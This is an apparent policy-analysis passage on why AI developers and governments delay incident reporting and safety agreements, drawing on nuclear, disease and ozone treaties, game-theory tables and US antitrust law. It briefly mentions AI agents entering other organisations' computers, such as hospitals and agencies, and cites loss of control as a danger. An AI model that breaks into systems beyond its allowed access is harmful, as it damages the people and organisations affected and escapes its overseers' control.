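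The International Atomic Energy Agency issued guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents in 1985, but they were voluntary. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could send significant radiation across a border, the state responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" and tell them when and where it happened. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon remains voluntary.

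Governments could agree quickly to share information about nuclear accidents because each might be the next victim. They also gave up little, since fallout that crosses a border reveals the accident anyway. AI incidents are easier to hide. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but Australia learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email.

A government has more to lose by reporting a disease than a firm has by sharing safety information. China was slow to report SARS in 2002 and 2003, and members of the World Health Organization (WHO) then revised the International Health Regulations. Since 2007, a government has had 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak, and another 24 to notify the WHO if it could become an international emergency. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm reports from doctors or the press, so a government that stays silent may not keep an outbreak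 secret.

When a state reports an outbreak, other governments often respond with trade or travel bans. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus promptly in November 2021, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. South Africa complained that these countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing.

Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, tested whether such fears slow reporting, using data on how promptly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that governments were sometimes unwilling to report outbreaks, not just unable to detect them. Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection*, found that the timeliness of outbreak discovery improved by about 7 per cent a year between 1996 and 2009, and the timeliness of public communication by about 6 per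 cent. The internet spread during the same years, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new regulations.

Worsnop's result suggests that better monitoring of AI agents will help developers discover incidents sooner but won't make them more willing to report. A regulator could reduce the incentive to wait by punishing a late report much more heavily than the incident itself. It shouldn't promise to overlook the incident, because a lawsuit against a careless developer may be justified in a way that many travel bans are not.

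The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. Later they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol could keep making the chemicals, but it had fewer customers each time another country joined. The trade restrictions did not apply to non-members that could show they were obeying the limits.

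The earlier example of six parties, where performing a duty takes 5 from a member and gives every party 2, can illustrate the effect. We also assume that an outsider loses 1 in trade for each member, and we leave out what members lose by trading less.

| Other parties that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |

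Once four others have joined, the last two parties do better by joining too. Without the trade restrictions, they would always do better by staying out. A minimum-participation clause can help attract the first members, and trade restrictions can then bring in the rest. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, though the treaty had other advantages. Industry was developing substitutes, and developing countries received money and an extra ten years to comply.

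AI developers couldn't safely agree to stop dealing with an outsider, because such an agreement between competitors may be an illegal boycott. A government could do something similar by buying AI only from developers that report incidents on time.

### Holding out for better terms

The political scientist James Fearon distinguishes delay before an agreement from cheating after it. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he argues that states must first agree on the terms of cooperation and then enforce them. If they expect to deal with one another for a long time, enforcement is easier, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But bargaining is also harder, because the terms will apply for longer and each state has more to gain by holding out for better ones.

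Suppose A and B can choose between two versions of an agreement. A gains 5 a year and B gains 3 under the first version, and these amounts are swapped under the second. Neither gains anything until they agree. B can accept the first version now, or hold out for a year in the hope that A gives in.

| Years that the issue will matter | B accepts now | B holds out and A gives in | B holds out, then accepts |
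|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 45 | 27 |

B should accept immediately if the issue will matter for two years, but if it will matter for ten, B should hold out whenever it thinks A has more than a one-in-six chance of giving in.

A party that has not joined an agreement may therefore still strongly want it. Google and Meta, for example, have not signed the Paris call. They may object to its terms, or they may be happy to let others carry the burden. One way to find out is to change the terms. A developer that was holding out for better terms should then join, whereas a free-rider will probably raise another objection.

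### Firms and states compared

A government can compel a developer to stop delaying by passing a law or using an existing one, but nobody could do the same to the United States or China. Concerns about two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, led the US government to put export controls on them for 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

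But this power does little when governments leave safety duties voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model.

The prospect of a law can also cause delay. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and that Representative Lori Trahan was then reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A developer might reasonably wait for the final rules before building an expensive reporting system.

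Unlike states, companies have directors with legal duties to shareholders. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists these duties and private lawsuits among the risks for companies that agree to slow down. Roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A slowdown would therefore worry many people besides the developers' own shareholders.

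Investors can also make disclosure faster. Under a rule that the US securities regulator adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A small breach of someone else's system might not qualify, and the company decides when it is sure that an incident is material. Still, a listed developer has a duty to its shareholders that no state has to its bondholders in quite this form.

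Employees can leave a company, and some speak openly about it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing development. OpenAI helped write the petition, so the staff weren't necessarily defying their employers.

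A company that expects someone to leak an incident has less reason to hide it. Officials also leak, but a state can imprison them for it, which a company can't do. In the earlier example about hidden incidents, silence was the better choice only if the chance of exposure was below one in three. Every employee who knows about an incident and might leave raises that chance. But the dismissals at OpenAI could lower it if they frighten the remaining staff.

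**Bankruptcy and takeover.** A developer that may run out of money next year has little reason to worry about losing its place in a sharing group the year after. It might put off an audit to save cash, or to avoid a bad report while it looks for a buyer. The buyer might then drop any voluntary pledge. States seldom disappear, and their successors often take over their treaties, as Russia did with the Soviet Union's duties under the nuclear convention. A bond paid in advance would help with financially weak companies, because they would already have handed over the money.

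An AI model may lead its competitors for only a few months, while treaties can last for decades. By Fearon's reasoning, developers should find it easier than states do to agree on terms, but harder to keep their promises. Developers have missed deadlines and weakened their promises to pause, which fits the second prediction. The first has less support, since the Frontier Model Forum took 20 months to reach a sharing agreement.

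Companies and states both care about being ahead, but for different reasons. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a company can profit when information it shares strengthens a rival, because both can then charge more. A state may refuse an exchange that benefits both sides if it thinks the other would gain more and could turn that into a military advantage, so it tends to hold back until it can arrange an even trade. Frontier developers think more like states if they believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will take most of the market.

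OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let outsiders work on their premises, and a court can make them hand over documents. A state that uses AI in its armed forces would be much less willing to let a foreign inspector watch a training run. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the joint pause that Anthropic would support depends on checks in more than one country. Developers in one country could probably set up such checks much sooner than two rival governments could, so a plan that starts with both groups will be delayed by the governments.

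States can agree to limit what their industries produce, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. Companies that make such an agreement may be breaking competition law, which gives them a good reason, or at least an excuse, to wait.

### What competitors may tell each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, and a company can't defend itself by explaining why it took part.

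The table combines the distinctions in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* with Felstead's analysis of pauses.

| Activity | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer pauses on its own | Little | It has made no agreement |
| Developers exchange threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, incident reports or defensive techniques | Fairly low | The information is technical and needn't reveal prices, customers or plans |
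| Developers discuss capabilities, training investment or release dates | Higher | They could use the information to coordinate their products |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Uncertain | They make no direct agreement, but one developer's failed test stops the others' work |
| Developers agree with each other to pause | High | A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output |

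Most of the safety information covered by the Frontier Model Forum's agreement belongs in the second row. The agreement's third category, dangerous capabilities, could belong in the third row if a warning revealed what an unreleased model can do or when it will come out.

An agreed pause is the hardest case. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer then notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe. The scheme works better if the developers commit in advance, check on each other and punish anyone who carries on. But those features would also help a prosecutor prove that the developers had made an agreement and show its terms.

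Developers couldn't count on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. A society of professional engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might treat a risk of catastrophe differently. Finding out would still take a company years, and it could face triple damages and lawsuits from customers and state governments.

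Legal doubt can slow even low-risk exchanges. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. A company can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion on a specific plan, but this often takes months, which is too long when a flaw needs fixing immediately.

The article comes from people who had proposed a law on the subject and advised the sponsors of a bill in Congress, so they have an interest in making the problem look serious. It also says that American developers aren't working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. This seems too strong, since the press reported in April that Forum members had exchanged warnings. The Forum's director says more precisely that members have talked cautiously about how to identify copying but not about how to counter it.

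Competition law explains only some kinds of delay. It may deter a developer from agreeing on a pause with a rival or telling it about an unreleased model. It has little to do with whether a developer tells the government about an incident or warns an organisation hacked by the developer's own agents. Google, for example, didn't need a competitor's agreement to disclose its breaches.

### An exemption or clearer guidance

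Felstead set out four remedies in March 2026, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*:

- **Extend the law on joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees qualifying ventures a hearing under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, as long as they were public, temporary and open to review.
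- **Copy the law on cybersecurity.** Congress could add the risks of frontier AI to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, or pass a similar law.
- **Write new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They could replace it and include safe harbours for AI safety research.
- **Invite requests for review.** The Justice Department could encourage developers to submit specific plans for its opinion.

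Guidelines would probably be enough for sharing vulnerabilities, which mostly carries little legal risk already, but they wouldn't make an agreed pause legally safe, because they don't bind courts, private plaintiffs or state governments. In a later article, Felstead adds that if the law required developers to stop at a given level of danger, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy.

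Simply restoring the old guidelines might do little for the largest developers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that the guidelines presumed cooperation to be legal under the rule of reason if the participants' combined market share was no more than 20 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would very likely exceed that share together, although a few start-ups working together might not.

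The cybersecurity law is also an uncertain model, because Congress extended it only until 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives had voted to keep it until 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not agreed. A company is less likely to build a permanent sharing system if the legal protection for sharing may soon expire.

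In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill similar to Felstead's second idea. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about certain AI dangers, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure, theft by hostile states and loss of control. It would also protect agreements to delay developing or releasing an AI system.

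Under the bill, companies would have to tell the Justice Department about an agreed delay before it began. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and "exclusively" to reduce the danger, meaning that any other purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the danger overall.

In a statement from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI said that companies with legal protection would "lose the excuse for staying silent", but they would still have other reasons to stay silent. Under the bill, as under the cybersecurity law, a developer could receive protected warnings and send none. The bill sets no maximum length for an agreed delay. The notices to the Justice Department would be confidential, so outsiders could not tell from them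 whether a developer had paused or for how long.

It is unclear how close the bill came to passing. A Bloomberg article, reprinted in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), cites one unnamed person who said Congress had folded the proposal into the defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports only that senators tried to add it. Congress had not released the final defence bill as of early December.

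Developers disagree about whether they need a waiver to discuss safety with each other. Amodei asked for a narrow one covering certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for one. He compared this work to airlines helping each other with safety. Both could be right if Lehane meant exchanging safety information and Amodei meant coordinating the pace of development, but neither company had said exactly which kinds of cooperation would need a waiver.

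Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was especially suspicious because the companies asking for an antitrust exemption also wanted new regulations, which he thought would protect them from newcomers. He was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But he opposed the withdrawal of the old guidelines in 2024, so he may be open to new ones.

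Officials from the previous administration also rejected an exemption. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Most of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar view, but many also wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that reduce competition.

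Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, said in September that any frontier developer could have a meeting. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This is some evidence that antitrust law wasn't the main thing keeping developers from sharing, since a company eager to share could have asked. By 7 October, however, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

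### The objection from smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called Amodei's plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's leading companies to shape regulation. He said a small group with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Safety duties often cost about the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose a rule requires embedded evaluators and an incident team, which together cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The larger company might support the rule partly because it burdens smaller competitors more, even if it also believes in the rule.

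Such a rule could also cause delay. A small developer that expects large ones to write the standards has a reason to stay out and bargain for better terms, and outsiders could mistake this for free-riding. Cohere objected to a waiver but signed the Paris call later that autumn, so it didn't object to every safety pledge.

The current legal uncertainty is bad for small developers too. Just Security points out that no start-up belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and that small companies have less money for lawyers. The protections in the Schiff and Banks bill would also apply to small developers, but legal permission to talk wouldn't oblige Forum members to include them.

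A fairer scheme would let any developer join on published terms. The most expensive duties could depend on how capable a developer's models are, so a small company with modest models would only have to report incidents. Small developers should also help write the standards. This would take longer, and the largest developers could use the extra talks as a reason to postpone duties they could perform now.

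### Foreign rivals as a reason to wait

Developers often say they can't slow down because competitors abroad won't. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Axios reports that American policymakers make a similar argument, fearing that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

These arguments reinforce each other because each party is waiting for another. The US government doesn't restrain its developers because Chinese ones might overtake them. Without a law, each US developer has no assurance that its domestic competitors will hold back, so it keeps going too. China's government sees no restraint in the United States, so it has little reason to restrain its own companies.

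Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, but that copying had helped cut this lead to between 4 and 6 months. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would fit within the remaining lead. Two 90-day waits could use up that lead if foreign developers did not slow down.

If Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models, they may slow down when American companies hold back releases, because they will have less to copy. Just Security mentions forthcoming work by Saif Khan on whether limited releases could help rebuild the American lead. Every American developer with a comparable model would have to take part, because access to one such model would be enough for copying. Slowing only releases would therefore carry less risk of helping China than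 slowing research, but competition law may prevent both.

Foreign competition is also a poor excuse for failing to report an incident. A developer doesn't fall behind China by telling a hospital or a government agency that its agents have entered their systems. A company that cites China as a reason for delaying its incident reports should have to explain what a Chinese developer would learn from them.

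The US government has been more willing to slow its rivals than its own developers. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to use the defence bill to tighten limits on sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If these limits lengthened the American lead, American developers would have more room to be careful. The limits could also make China less willing to share information about accidents.

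The United States and China have made a small start on sharing. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Their next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether it took place, or whether either government has used the channel to report an incident.

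The channel has a similar purpose to the nuclear convention, but a government can share only what it knows. Under California's law, incident reports go to the state, as they will under New York's, and the known milestones of the White House accord don't include incident reporting. The US government could therefore learn about an accident from the press, much as the Soviet Union's neighbours learned about Chernobyl from their own instruments. A federal reporting duty would make the channel more useful, and the US could introduce one without waiting for China.

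The two governments could start with a narrow duty to warn each other. Each would report within 24 hours of learning that an AI system from its territory had entered computers in the other's. A government would gain little by keeping quiet, since the victim might find out anyway. The warning could give the time and the affected system without describing the model. Accidents inside a developer's own network are easier to hide and reveal more about its capabilities, so reporting those could wait until each government had seen how the other handled the simpler cases.
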